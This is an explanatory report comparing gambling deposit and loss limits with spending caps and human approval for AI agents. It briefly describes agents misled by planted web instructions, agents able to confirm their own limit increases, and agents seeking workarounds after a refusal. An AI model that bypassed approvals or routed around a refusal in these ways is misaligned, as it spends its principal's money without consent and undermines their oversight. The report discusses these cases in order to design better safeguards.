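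In the Åland trial, about a third of the gamblers who set a limit after being prompted later raised or removed it despite a seven-day delay on increases, so a wait doesn't stop everyone. The share of British customers who let a request for a higher limit lapse would show how much the second confirmation adds, but RTS 12D doesn't require companies to publish it.

Since October 2024, players in the Netherlands have had to contact the gambling company for a conversation before setting a gross deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24. Companies must also warn existing customers with higher limits about the risks and tell them what help is available. According to Kansspelautoriteit, the vast majority of new players set limits above these amounts before the rule began, but the share then fell below half and stayed fairly stable.

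Having to contact the company clearly changed the limits people chose. Its effect on their losses is less clear, because the €700 threshold for net deposits began on the same day. As in the bet365 trial, many of the old limits were probably too high to affect deposits. A large minority may still have been willing to contact the company to get a high limit.

A waiting period can also give other people time to object, as in Germany's rules on self-exclusion. People who barred themselves from gambling can apply to end the ban, which takes another week. If someone else requested the ban, such as a relative, the wait is a month. The German states explain that the longer period gives that person time to request a new ban. Such a wait can be useful even if the gambler's state of mind doesn't change.

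### Checking whether a gambler can afford more

Some rules, such as the Dutch exception to the €700 threshold, make a higher limit depend on the customer's finances. In Germany, companies can raise a customer's monthly deposit limit from €1,000 to €10,000 or €30,000 if the customer can afford it.

The German states' expert advisers object to companies relying only on a credit score, because it doesn't show what a person can afford to lose. A credit score mainly estimates how likely someone is to repay debts. A person with a modest income who always pays the phone bill on time may score very well and still be unable to afford losing €10,000 a month. Bank statements or proof of income would be better evidence, but they are more intrusive and take longer to check. The advisers want closer supervision of these exemptions and immediate penalties for companies that break the rules.

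Before raising an agent's spending cap, its principal should check what the job needs and how much money is available. A record of 500 small purchases without a mistake doesn't show that the agent's next job needs $1,000 or that the principal can spare the money. In a company, checking may mean asking whoever manages the budget, since the employee who wants the job finished may not know what else the money has to cover.

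### Letting the agent ask but not decide

Companies already let employees request money that they can't approve themselves. Revolut's *Card requests approval processes* describes a business account setting that lets staff request a higher card limit. By default, the account's owner decides whether to approve it.

An agent can work under the same rule. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system in which an agent can request a change to its spending policy but can't make the change. The software accepts a new policy only with the owner's digital signature, and raising a spending limit also requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Wang acknowledges that this protection no longer holds if the agent can directly reach the software that signs payments. Wang hypothesises that the system will block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or referring at most 5% of legitimate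 ones, but leaves testing this to future work.

The principal also needs to confirm the change by a method the agent can't use. When someone changes the spending policy on an agent's wallet, Circle emails a one-time code to confirm it. This works well if the agent can't read the mailbox, but people often give agents access to their email to handle bookings and receipts. An agent with that access might be able to request a higher limit and enter the code itself. A fingerprint or face scan on the principal's phone is safer.

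The request should show figures from the payment records, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The principal needs to see how much the agent has spent, what the new total would be and how much of the job is done, because "Increase by $50" sounds harmless even if it is the sixth such increase. Stripe, a payments company, has a sensible rule for individual purchases. If an agent discovers at checkout that a $35 order will cost $75, it must ask the customer to approve the full $75. The original approval for $35 stays valid if the increase fails, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*.

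Reductions should take effect at once, as they do in gambling. More people can reasonably be allowed to reduce a cap than to raise it, because the worst result of a reduction is usually an interrupted job. A lower cap can't recover money already spent. Suppose an agent has spent $60 and reserved another $50 when its principal cuts the cap from $200 to $100. The software should refuse new payments and cancel the $50 reservation if the seller hasn't received the payment yet.

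### Does a principal need time to cool off?

A cooling-off period assumes that a person will judge better after waiting. But a principal who receives an agent's request for more money may already be calm, in which case a day's wait delays the job without improving the decision.

Calm people can still make predictable mistakes, and they often find it hard to abandon something they have already paid for. Suppose an agent has spent $190 of a $200 cap on a market report and needs another $150 to finish. The $190 is gone either way, so the agent should continue only if the report is worth more than $150 to the principal. If it is worth $100, the agent should stop. If it is worth $250, the agent should continue, even though the total of $340 is more than the report is worth. A night's sleep might help the principal decide, but a screen that shows the cost of finishing and has the principal enter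 what the result is worth would address the mistake directly and take less than a minute.

The estimate of the remaining cost may be wrong. If the agent first estimated that the report would cost $120 and has already spent $190, the principal has good reason to doubt that another $150 will be enough.

Deadlines and sales tactics can also pressure the principal. A website may claim that a price will expire in ten minutes, and the agent may pass the claim on. A compulsory wait would defeat this tactic, but it would also make the principal miss genuine offers.

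A good compromise is to allow one-off increases immediately and delay permanent ones. The principal could give the agent another $150 for the report, and the cap would return to $200 when the job ended. For a permanent increase, the software would wait 24 hours and ask again, as British gambling companies must. Few principals would need a permanently higher cap within the hour if they could pay for the urgent job. The delay would also give a colleague or partner time to object, provided the software notified them when the wait began.

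### Products that ask before a purchase

The strictest products require a human to approve every purchase. Stripe's Link, a consumer wallet, is the best-documented example. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced the version for agents, which works as follows.

The agent finds a product and sends Link a "spend request" with the seller, the amount and a description of at least 100 characters. The customer has 30 minutes to approve it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. Link then gives the agent a card number that works once, so the agent never sees the customer's real card details. If the customer doesn't answer, the request expires and the agent can't buy anything.

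One weakness of human approval is that the agent supplies the description the customer reads. An agent that has misunderstood the task can describe the wrong purchase convincingly, and one that has read planted instructions on a web page may repeat a false explanation. Customers also approve an amount, not a particular item. Stripe's *Link agent wallet FAQ* says customers are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them.

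Meta uses Link in Muse, its personal agent. Stripe reports that customers approve the total for each purchase in Muse's chat window. This is convenient, but the approval request appears in the same place as the agent's messages. If the agent could answer the request itself, or make an ordinary message look like an approval request, the approval would offer little protection. Requesting approval in a separate app makes both problems less likely.

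Other products let the principal decide how much to supervise. Robinhood, an American brokerage and banking app, offers a virtual credit card for agents. Robinhood (2026) says the customer sets the spending limit and chooses whether purchases need manual approval. According to Fortune (2026), customers can also ask for a notification when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount, but a notification alone doesn't stop the payment.

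Businesses can require approval only for larger payments. Fireblocks, which provides wallets for digital currencies, lets companies require human approval for payments above a threshold. Companies can also cap each payment and the total per hour or day. Ramp's *Payments* describes agent cards that draw on an employee's existing funds and follow the limits and approval rules of those funds.

| Product | When a human must approve | Limit on total spending |
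|---|---|---|
| Stripe's Link wallet | Every purchase | A daily limit that the customer can't raise |
| Robinhood's agent card | Every purchase, if the customer chooses this | An optional monthly cap |
| Fireblocks | Payments above a chosen threshold | An hourly or daily cap |
| Ramp's agent card | Depends on the fund's existing rules | The fund's spending limit |

Stripe may also stop asking customers for approval every time. It planned to let them choose when agents can act without further approval, according to a launch statement quoted by sysdesign-wiki. That would save customers time, and the data on how people answer approval requests suggest it might not make small purchases much less safe.

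### How carefully people approve

Most of the data come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe.

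To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check by an AI model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point.

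Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. People may check more carefully when their own money is at stake, and a $400 charge for headphones is easier to judge than a line of code. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the beginning and the end.

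Other evidence also suggests that people tire of being asked for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than from growing trust.

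People do object when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on agents in 44% of turns. Users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so these figures don't measure how well people spot danger. But they suggest that a principal should approve a trip as a whole, with the flight, hotel and total price on one screen, instead of answering a separate request for each booking.

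Experienced users tend to require approval less often and watch the agent more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching works for code because a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but interrupting an agent after it has paid for a non-refundable ticket is too late.

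### A lounge pass nobody asked for

One experiment tested how people who don't work in software approve an agent's purchases. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of the seven were purchases, a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

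One group of participants had to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Share of requests approved | Asked about every action | Asked when an AI reviewer was unsure | Set their own rules |
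|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules let people pre-commit, but they achieved little because most people didn't use them to decide anything in advance. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people in the third group chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to buy something. Across all four kinds of action, the group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules.

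It isn't clear why people who had set rules approved more, but perhaps setting a rule made them feel protected. Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random assignment, and its members saw a request only if their rule was "ask", so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Fewer requests didn't make people more careful. The third group had to answer about 11 on average, compared with 18 for those asked about everything.

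Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone might be glad of a lounge pass they hadn't thought to request, and nobody was spending real money. But the AI reviewer had correctly referred every unrequested action to a human, and people still approved almost half of them. An approval request should therefore identify any purchase that wasn't part of the original task, so that the principal doesn't have to remember what they asked for.

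*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the main alternative to constant approval requests is often an AI reviewer that users can barely control. A modest spending cap is another option, because it limits the damage from small purchases that nobody checks.

### Five purchases of $40

Requiring approval only above a threshold reduces the number of requests, but it can allow a lot of spending without approval. An agent that needs approval for any purchase over $50 can buy five items at $40 each, spending $200 without asking. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the rule, because a shop may split an order into several payments, or five sub-agents may each buy one item.

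A cumulative threshold applies to the total spent since the principal last reviewed the purchases. The table shows the case where the principal approves every request and the total returns to zero after each approval.

| Purchase | Total spent | Approval above $50 per purchase | Approval above $50 of unreviewed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Second | $80 | Not needed | Needed |
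| Third | $120 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fourth | $160 | Not needed | Needed |
| Fifth | $200 | Not needed | Not needed |

The agent can never spend more than $50 between reviews. This works only if the approval screen lists the earlier purchases, because otherwise the principal will review only the second and fourth purchases. The running total must also include every sub-agent's spending. If the principal refuses the second purchase, the total stays at $40, so any later purchase over $10 will need approval.

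Another option is to require approval based on the number of purchases. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that can require approval when a business account's requests in a given period pass a threshold. Such a rule would catch a burst of $40 purchases, but it would also stop a burst of 40-cent purchases.

A refusal can lead to the same problem. Coding agents often look for another way to do a task after a user refuses permission, and one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary. If a principal refuses to approve an $80 jacket, a shopping agent might try to buy a $45 one from another shop. That is helpful if the principal objected to the price, but not if they didn't want a jacket. The refusal screen should let the principal say which, and if they didn't want a jacket, the software should block other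 purchases for the same purpose.

A principal can estimate where to set the threshold from the cost of checking a request. If a wrong purchase wastes its full price, checking is worthwhile above

$$T = \frac{t}{pq}$$

where *t* is the cost of the time spent on each request, *p* is the share of proposed purchases that are wrong, and *q* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose checking takes 20 seconds of someone's time, worth $30 an hour, or about 17 cents. One proposed purchase in 100 is wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, roughly what people asked about every action managed in Yan's study, the threshold should be about $28. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it should be about $123, and at 5% about $333.

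A low threshold can therefore be counterproductive, because it produces more requests, which may make people less attentive, and checking small purchases is then no longer worth the time. It is better to ask about small purchases only when something looks wrong. If 4% of the purchases flagged by a trigger are bad, having the more careful reviewer check them is worthwhile above about $7, even though most of the alerts are false.

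The formula doesn't apply to every purchase. A $15 monthly subscription costs $180 a year, so the principal should compare the yearly price with the threshold. Some cheap purchases, such as the wrong medicine, also have consequences much larger than their price.

### Who bears the loss

If a principal authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on headphones and it buys a bad pair for $90, the principal has to pay for them, subject to the shop's return policy. It is less obvious who should pay if the agent spends $140 or buys a games console.

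In the United States, whether a customer is responsible for an agent's payment depends on how the agent paid. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by Goodwin, a law firm that advises payment companies, explains that customers who give someone else their payment details are generally responsible to the bank for the resulting payments. For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, the law presumes that the customer authorised a payment if they gave the agent their payment details, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. The bank may be responsible if the customer had told it that the agent's permission had ended, or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

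Credit cards offer consumers a little more protection. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had authority or reasonably appeared to have it, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the customer can dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. When the customer wins, the seller usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns sellers that customers who dislike an agent's choice may try to dispute it as a delivery problem.

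Companies have less protection. For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept even a payment that nobody authorised.

A principal who can't recover the money from the bank or the seller may try to recover it from the company that provides the agent. This is the least settled part of the law. No statute deals specifically with agents that exceed their instructions, so the result depends on what the principal said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within the customer's stated terms but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer never mentioned connection times, but could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious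 condition.

Visa's rules may help settle such disputes. Companies that offer these payments must verify the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. A company that follows the rules will probably avoid a fine from Visa, but its customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

A customer with a complaint may have to contact several companies. Stripe handles complaints about charges above the approved amount, but sends customers to the seller if the wrong item arrives and to the agent's provider if the agent chose the wrong product. A few companies offer guarantees. MetaMask, which makes a digital-currency wallet, covers up to $10,000 a month in losses on agents' transactions that it has judged safe, according to its *Architecture*. Separate terms restrict who is eligible and what is covered.

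These rules give principals another reason to set caps outside the agent's instructions. If "spend no more than $100" appears only in a prompt, the bank may treat a $140 payment as authorised, and the principal will have to dispute it afterwards. If the card has a $100 limit, the payment should fail. When a principal withdraws an agent's permission, they should cancel its card or key and tell the bank, because the bank may not be responsible for payments made before it knew.

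## Checking that limits are enforced, and who gains when they are not

A card with a $100 limit should refuse a $140 payment, but the principal can't be sure it will until someone tries one. Limits can fail in practice even when the rules make them binding, as happened at Melbourne's casino soon after its limits became compulsory.

### 22 customers who played past their limit

Since 14 December 2023, anyone using a gambling machine at Crown Melbourne has needed a YourPlay card with a binding limit on time or money. The state regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), found that 22 customers kept playing after reaching their limits between December 2023 and July 2024. Over roughly the same months, ten customers got cards linked to accounts not in their legal names, which could give someone a second limit.

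According to the VGCCC's *In the matter of disciplinary action against Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2025), the cause was inadequate staff training, not a systemic fault or a deliberate act by the casino. Crown retrained its staff and disciplined those involved. It also introduced a weekly report on changes to customers' limits, which suggests staff may have altered limits that should have stayed fixed. If so, the machines may have worked correctly but applied the wrong limit.

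The regulator considered a fine but chose a letter of censure. Some of the breaches came only nine days after the rules took effect. Crown had reported the 22 cases itself and taken remedial action before the regulator issued a formal notice. The cases involved a small share of the people who played in those months. In VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025), the regulator's chair, Chris O'Neill, warned of more serious action if Crown breached the rules again.

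The leniency is defensible, since a heavy fine for self-reported breaches might discourage future reports. But the regulator was relying on a company that earns money when customers keep playing. Nobody outside Crown can tell from the decision whether the casino missed other cases.

Some regulators also inspect machines themselves. In 2025–26, inspectors in the Australian Capital Territory visited 32 venues and checked 647 machines, according to the ACT Gambling and Racing Commission's *2025-26 Electronic Gaming Machine Compliance Program* (2026). Among other things, they checked that the machines didn't accept A$50 or A$100 notes. An inspector could similarly test a spending limit by setting it at A$10, losing A$10 and trying to keep playing.

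### Where gambling companies' revenue comes from

Gambling companies have a financial reason not to look hard for such failures. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed 139,152 British accounts at seven large companies over the year to June 2019 and ranked customers by how much they staked.

| Customers | Share of revenue |
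|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year, but a typical loss was only a few thousand pounds because people bet their winnings again. Forrest and McHale ranked customers by stakes because about a tenth of them finished the year ahead. If they had ranked by losses, the biggest losers would have accounted for more than 100% of revenue.

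Other industries also depend on their best customers, but less so. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers provided 67% of sales on average.

These companies would lose about 19% of their revenue if a limit halved the losses of their top 1% of customers, but only 0.5% if the bottom half of their customers left. A limit that restrains heavy gamblers therefore costs a company far more than one that only annoys other customers.

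The figures help explain why the industry fights binding limits so hard, as it has in three Australian states. They don't show that companies sabotage limits. Heavy spending also isn't the same as harm, since some people in the top 1% can afford their losses.

### Tasmania's player card

In 2022 Tasmania's gambling regulator recommended requiring players to use a card on every gambling machine in the state. The government agreed and planned to introduce the card in 2025. It would have had default loss limits of A$100 a day, A$500 a month and A$5,000 a year. Players could have changed these limits, but to raise them they would have had to show that they could afford the losses.

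The hospitality industry opposed the card from the start. Steve Old, who ran the Tasmanian Hospitality Association, called it "a slap in the face" for customers and small businesses, according to the Tasmanian Department of State Growth's *RTI Cashless Gaming Disclosure Log*. In November 2024 the government postponed the card indefinitely, citing its cost and complexity. In June 2025 it said it would not introduce a card without a national approach.

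The Tasmanian Legislative Council's *Hansard* (2026) records criticism from Meg Webb, a member of the council, who said a 173-page delivery plan had shown the card could work. She also said that Michael Ferguson, the former treasurer who had championed the card, blamed what happened on pressure from the gambling lobby. Webb and Ferguson both wanted the card, so their account of the government's motives is partisan.

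The government had meanwhile commissioned its own study of the card. Deloitte's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025) estimates that the card would cut machine players' total gambling losses by 23% to 46%, after allowing for money they would move to other kinds of gambling. In its central scenario, the number of problem gamblers falls from 1,785 to 1,225. The gambling machine and hospitality industries together lose A$395 million between 2024 and 2030, but the rest of the economy gains A$625 million because people spend the money elsewhere and work more productively. The net gain is A$230 million and 209 jobs.

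These figures come from a Deloitte model that assumed the card would reduce spending on machines, so they can't show whether it would. The study also leaves out the cost of building the system and the tax the government would lose, so the A$230 million isn't a full account of costs and benefits.

Deloitte also expected a cashless card without limits to increase losses, because players would no longer have to stop to get more money. In its scenarios, compulsory limits offset almost all of that increase.

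The government published the study on 23 January 2026, the same day it announced a different set of measures. The treasurer presented them as a way to protect vulnerable people while respecting individual choice (Abetz, 2026). Gambling rooms would close for seven hours a day instead of four, and venues would use facial recognition to spot people who had excluded themselves. But venues could also install cash machines, and players could load money with a paper ticket instead of coins.

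The Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission (2026), the regulator that had recommended the card, replied that nobody had consulted it. It had no evidence that any of the new measures would reduce harm and feared that many would increase it. Players can withdraw A$200 a day at a venue, and a cash machine with a A$400 limit would triple the amount available. Facial recognition can help only people already excluded. In February 2026 there were 306 self-exclusions and 133 bans by venues, while about 51,000 Tasmanians use the machines each year.

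### A trial with 14 users

To stop money laundering through gambling machines, the NSW Government (2023) promised in February 2023 to make every machine in New South Wales cashless by the end of 2028. A new government then set up an independent panel and an optional trial.

The Broome Advertiser's *Pokies panel pushes to keep cash for gamblers* reports that the trial had just 14 "genuine users", only three of whom were willing to help with further research. In an earlier, smaller trial, five of the ten people who tested the limit-setting feature went over their limit, according to Focus Gaming News' *Report released on first NSW cashless gaming trial*, so the limits evidently didn't stop them from spending more.

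The panel still recommended compulsory accounts by 2028, though players could continue after reaching the default limits, according to AAP's *Pokies panel pushes to keep cash for gamblers*. Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Panel feedback on draft recommendations* includes the objection that the panel's terms of reference required supporting evidence from the trial, and that there was none. The state's premier, Chris Minns, called the trial "largely ineffective" and suggested the government might drop the policy. Advocacy groups accused Minns of misrepresenting the findings, according to Focus Gaming News' *New South Wales premier criticised over response to cashless pokies trial*.

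The objection about evidence was correct, but the trial gave no evidence against compulsory accounts either. It offered people an optional card while they could still use cash, and they mostly used cash. We can infer very little from this about what would happen if everyone needed an account.

New South Wales hasn't abandoned the idea completely. In August 2026, the government announced a package that includes technology to make account-based play possible. The state's Council of Social Service welcomed the package but said it left out the panel's most important measures for preventing harm, according to News Of The Area's *Gambling reforms welcomed but fall short* (2026).

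### Victoria's trial and its missing results

Victoria planned to extend Crown's system to pubs and clubs. It originally scheduled a three-month trial for mid-2025 and a rollout to all 26,000 machines by the end of 2027, according to LiSTNR's *Victoria pushes for mandatory pre-commitment cards to tackle gambling issues*. Parliament passed the law in May 2025, but the government postponed the trial.

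In July the Victorian Government's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025) announced a new date and 43 venues for the trial. All players there would need a card but could choose whether to set a limit. The Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025) called this a waste of time because compulsory cards had been in use at Crown for more than 18 months. The council in Monash, one of the three trial areas, withdrew its support the next day because the trial had no compulsory binding limits, according to papers from Nillumbik Shire Council (2025). According to the record of the Parliament of Victoria (2025), the minister, Enver Erdogan, replied that the trial had always been about cards.

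The trial took place in October and November 2025. In May 2026, Erdogan told a parliamentary committee that the rollout was "progressing" but gave no results and no completion date (Parliament of Victoria, *Inquiry into the 2026–27 Budget Estimates*, 2026). A year after the trial ended, the government doesn't appear to have published any results. Even good data from the trial couldn't show the effect of compulsory limits, because players could choose not to set a limit.

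Governments also have a conflict of interest, because a limit that worked would reduce their tax revenue as well as the venues' income. Victoria collected A$1.4 billion in gambling machine taxes in 2024, according to PubTIC, a trade publication for pubs.

An October 2026 bill in the Australian Capital Territory would require everyone who plays gambling machines to have a verified account and set a loss limit (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*).

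### The industry's case

Pubs and clubs argue that compulsory cards will lead to job losses and drive customers away. After Sydney's Star casino introduced identity cards and restricted cash, its average daily revenue fell 17% from the month before, which the company attributed to the new rules. One month is a short baseline, and some customers may have gone to pubs that still took cash. But the fall does suggest that such rules significantly reduce venues' revenue.

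Deloitte's model supports part of the industry's argument, since hospitality shrinks in every scenario. More jobs elsewhere won't help the owner of a small-town pub that relies on its machines. AHA NSW, which represents hotels, wants the government to study the effect on revenue and employment first, especially in regional areas and border towns. The request is reasonable, but the industry would be more credible if it also said what result would persuade it to accept the card.

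The argument about recreational players is weaker. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Deloitte's major report supports moving forward with pokies reform* that the vast majority of responsible players would lose nothing. That is slightly overstated, because Deloitte expected some occasional players to stop rather than register for a card. But someone who gives up an occasional A$20 session rather than register loses much less than someone who loses A$5,000 they can't afford.

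Dave Tomsic, who runs venues in Victoria, told PubTIC that restrictions only push people online. This is a good argument for applying limits to online gambling too. *A better bet* (Sathanapally, Griffiths and Baldwin, 2024), a report for the Grattan Institute think tank, recommends compulsory loss limits for gambling in venues and online, and compares them to a seatbelt.

### Who earns when an agent overspends

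A model provider that charges by the token earns more when an agent gets stuck in a loop. A payment company that takes a fee on each purchase earns it whether or not anyone wanted the purchase, and a seller keeps the money unless the customer returns the goods. Flat monthly subscriptions reverse the provider's incentive, because extra use raises its computing costs but not its revenue. A provider that sells both kinds of plan may therefore enforce usage limits on subscriptions more strictly than caps on metered accounts.

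The conflict is still milder than in gambling. A company that spends $50,000 a month on agents usually wants the work done, so a provider can stop runaway jobs without losing its best customers. Refunds and disputes also make unwanted spending less profitable. But nobody seems to have published how much of providers' revenue comes from usage that customers didn't want, so outsiders can't judge how strong the incentive is to leave limits unenforced.

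It would be a mistake to let one company choose the cap, apply it and be the only source of evidence that it worked.

The principal should choose the limit, because a provider that earns from usage gains from a generous default. The provider or card company often has to enforce the limit, since nobody else can refuse the charge. In that case, evidence that the limit was enforced should come from a source other than the enforcer. A principal can compare card statements with the limit, and can count model calls in their own software to check the provider's bill.

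The same separation makes sense inside a company. An employee who wants a job finished shouldn't be able to both raise the agent's spending cap and report on whether the agent stayed within it. Somebody else should see a weekly list of every cap change, as Crown's managers now do for changes to customers' limits.

A contract can also change who pays for a failure. Suppose the provider agrees never to bill more than the cap, and a fault lets an agent with a $200 cap use $700 of computing time. The principal pays $200 and the provider absorbs the other $500, which gives the provider a good reason to fix the fault.

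### Trying to break the cap

Before launch, the principal should try to exceed the cap using real payments, because some wallets don't apply limits to play money. Setting the cap at $5 keeps the test cheap.

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Buy something for $6 | The payment fails |
| Have ten sub-agents each request $2 at the same moment | No more than two payments go through |
| Spend $5 just before midnight and $5 just after | A rolling daily cap blocks the later payment |
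| Pay with a second card or key | The payment fails or counts towards the same $5 |
| Open another account under a different name | The new account gets no extra money |
| Ask a colleague or the provider's support staff to lift the cap | They refuse without the principal's confirmation |

The last two attempts check for the kinds of failure that occurred at Crown, which a test of the software alone would miss. The tester should also wait for the card statement and the provider's bill, because a log may show a payment as refused even though the money left the account.

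A few successful tests don't prove much about rare faults. If a cap holds in all 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. The principal should repeat the simultaneous requests many times, because the fault they test for depends on timing.

### Comparing three caps

An enforced cap may still be too high or too low. A company with many similar agents can test this by assigning them different caps at random and comparing the results. It should randomise whole agents rather than individual jobs, and give agents that share a wallet the same cap. Otherwise an agent with a low cap might pass its purchases to one with a higher cap.

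Suppose a company has 300 agents that order supplies for its branches. It caps weekly spending at $100 for 100 of them, $200 for another 100 and $400 for the rest. In this invented example, the results after four weeks are as follows.

| Result for each group of 100 agents | $100 cap | $200 cap | $400 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on capped accounts | $24,000 | $31,000 | $34,000 |
| Spending on other accounts | $6,500 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
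| Unwanted spending, all accounts | $900 | $1,100 | $2,900 |
| Valid purchases blocked | 210 | 40 | 6 |
| Jobs left unfinished | 60 | 12 | 3 |

Reviewers who don't know an agent's cap should decide which of its purchases were unwanted and which blocked purchases were valid. To measure how much spending moves elsewhere, the company has to check other cards, other agents' budgets and employees' expense claims.

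On the capped accounts, agents with the $100 cap spent $10,000 less than those with the $400 cap. But $5,500 of that spending moved to other accounts, so the overall reduction was $4,500. A company that looked only at the capped accounts would think it had saved more than twice as much as it had.

Lower spending isn't the goal in any case, because most of these purchases were useful. If each blocked purchase costs $5 of staff time and each unfinished job costs $40, the company can add those costs to the unwanted spending:

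- $100 cap: $900 + $1,050 + $2,400 = $4,350
- $200 cap: $1,100 + $200 + $480 = $1,780
- $400 cap: $2,900 + $30 + $120 = $3,050

The $200 cap's apparent advantage could depend on which group a single agent was in. Suppose one faulty agent in the $400 group reached its cap every week and wasted $1,600. If it had been randomly assigned to the $200 group instead, it could have wasted at most $800. The $200 cap would then have cost $2,580 and the $400 cap $1,450.

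A longer trial would help, but serious faults may be too rare for that to be enough. If one agent in 100 has such a fault during the trial, a given group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The company can reduce the effect of chance by planting the same faults in every group, such as a test seller whose website accepts payment but always reports an error. It should analyse the agents exposed to planted faults separately, and weight their losses by how often it expects each fault in normal use.
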